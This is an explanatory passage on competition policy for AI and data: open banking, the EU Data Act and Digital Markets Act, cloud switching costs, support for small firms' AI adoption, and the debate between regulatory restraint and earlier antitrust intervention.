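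This is fairly good evidence that access to data draws in entrants, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Countries were more likely to adopt the policy if their consumers already trusted these companies, and that trust could also have attracted investors. Investment also doesn't show that banks lost market share. In the researchers' model, open banking increases competition in lending but raises prices for customers who are costlier to serve or who prefer to keep their data private. Lenders may suspect that borrowers who refuse to share their data have something to hide.

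The result may not transfer easily to other industries. Bank transactions look much the same at every bank, whereas two retailers may record their stock quite differently. The OECD notes that sector regulators often control access to data such as health records and energy use, and that strict access terms meant to protect privacy can keep new firms out.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends the idea to connected machines. A farmer can have data from a tractor sent to an independent repair firm, but not to a platform that the EU has designated as a gatekeeper. Britain passed a law in 2025 that lets ministers create similar schemes in other industries. In the United States, a federal agency began reconsidering its 2024 rule on bank data within a year of issuing it. American courts can still order companies that violate antitrust law to share data. The OECD reports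 that the remedies in the government's case against Google's search business require Google to share data with AI competitors.

### Gatekeepers and cloud switching

A platform can use its control over access to customers to favour its own products. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for gatekeepers, which are very large platforms that businesses rely on to reach consumers. These rules have applied since March 2024, and gatekeepers that break them can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A gatekeeper may not unfairly rank its own products above others, or use its business customers' private data to compete with them. The second ban would address the risk that a shopping platform rents AI tools to its sellers, learns which products sell best and then copies them.

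The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the EU's Digital Markets Act covers an AI feature inside a designated service, such as a search engine, but may not cover a stand-alone chatbot, however many people use it. During the Act's first review, the Commission asked whether it dealt adequately with AI. The Commission also opened a proceeding on how Google should give other companies' AI services the same access to Android features as its own. There is little evidence yet on whether the Act has changed prices or entry among the businesses that use these platforms, so the argument for it depends mostly on past antitrust cases about search and app stores.

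Leaving a cloud provider is expensive. As adopted, the Data Act limits the notice a customer must give to two months and, from 12 January 2027, bans providers from charging customers to switch. The OECD reports that the UK competition authority proposed remedies for the same barriers, including lower fees for moving data.

Banning data-transfer fees removes only part of the cost of switching providers. Suppose a firm would pay $5,000 to move its data and would also need 400 hours of work at $50 an hour to rebuild its systems. The ban would cut the total from $25,000 to $20,000. Common technical standards would help more if rebuilding makes up most of the cost, but they are harder to write than a ban and can go out of date. A small firm that only subscribes to a finished tool would gain little directly from either measure.

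### Help for small firms

In 2024, 39% of large firms and 12% of small ones in OECD countries used AI. Firms that had not adopted it cited a lack of skills, old systems, high costs and legal uncertainty. If these are the real obstacles, stricter competition law won't remove them. Business at OECD, which represents employers' organisations, argues that a lack of money and expertise holds small firms back more often than anticompetitive conduct does.

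Governments can subsidise tools, provide shared infrastructure or pay for advice. In 2024, India launched a programme worth about $1.2 billion to expand computing capacity and build a shared dataset platform. Britain subsidised half the price of software, up to £5,000 per firm, but closed the scheme early in 2023 because few firms used it, which suggests that price was not the main obstacle. In Firooz and colleagues' model, a 3% subsidy would go mostly to large firms.

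The evidence for advice is stronger, though it is not specific to AI. In a randomised trial published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile plants free management consulting and found that productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Those plants had hundreds of workers, and a café could not afford similar consulting. AI could make advice cheaper, but the trial by Otis and colleagues suggests that weak firms also need help judging it. Of all these policies, training for small firms is the least likely to penalise firms for being efficient, but a government could spend a lot on firms that would have adopted AI anyway.

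### The case for restraint

ICLE argues that a competition authority should intervene only on strong evidence. It reasons that a mistaken ban on a practice that helps customers may last for years and discourage other firms from trying similar things, whereas the harm from wrongly allowing a practice fades as high prices attract new competitors.

Suppose a practice has a 40% chance of costing customers $100 million a year and a 60% chance of saving them $50 million a year. A ten-year ban has an expected cost of 0.6 × $50 million × 10, or $300 million in lost savings. If competitors would end any harm after three years, allowing the practice has an expected cost of 0.4 × $100 million × 3, or $120 million, so allowing it is better. If the harm would last ten years, that cost rises to $400 million, and the ban is better. The two costs are equal if the harm would last seven and a half years.

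The market for AI models fits the case for restraint well. Prices have fallen fast, newer models soon overtake the leading ones, and investors continue to fund new developers. Competitors quickly ended GPT-4's early lead, so action against it by a competition authority would have been unnecessary.

Business at OECD adds that authorities should not treat early adopters of AI with suspicion. Early adopters take the risk of experimenting, and later adopters can copy what works. If a retailer expects an investigation whenever its software wins many customers, it may invest less and leave its competitors less to learn from. Business at OECD still accepts intervention in individual cases where there is evidence of abuse.

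Rules can also hurt the small firms they are meant to help, because complying with them is a fixed cost. A legal review of a pricing tool, for example, may cost a small shop as much as a large chain. Europe's privacy law provides some evidence. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that after the law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store left and entry of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have been of little value, and privacy rules have other aims, but the finding shows that a broad digital rule can sharply reduce entry.

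### The case for acting earlier

Supporters of earlier intervention doubt that harm fades quickly. New landlords can't easily enter a city where rents are too high, because building flats takes years. A court approved compensation for renters in the RealPage settlements almost eight years after the start of the period they cover. In the Google search case, the government filed its complaint in 2020 and the court decided on remedies almost five years later, in 2025. The OECD notes that rules set in advance can help in fast-moving digital markets, where a firm's position may become entrenched before an ordinary case ends.

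The industries that use AI also differ from the market for AI models. Turnover among the largest listed US firms has slowed since 2000, which weakens the assumption that competitors will soon correct a mistake. The slowdown doesn't show that the leading firms abused their positions, but it makes waiting more harmful if some of them did.

Campaigners also argue that enforcing existing law is not premature regulation. Open Markets Institute's *Amicus Brief* in the Atlantic City case urges courts to treat collusion through shared software like collusion between people. This is a strong argument for acting against pricing tools that pool confidential data, because a ban on pooling still leaves each firm free to use AI on its own data. It is a much weaker argument for limiting the growth of firms that adopt AI, because the evidence linking that growth to higher prices is poor.

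A competition authority can also act quickly in a single case without writing a general rule. When Meta barred companies that mainly offer AI assistants from a WhatsApp service for businesses, Italy's authority imposed interim measures while it continued to investigate, and the European Commission and Brazil's authority opened inquiries. Interim measures protect competitors during a long case, and the authority can lift them if it clears the company. But they can harm a company that has done nothing wrong, so they suit cases where a competitor could be shut out before the investigation ends.
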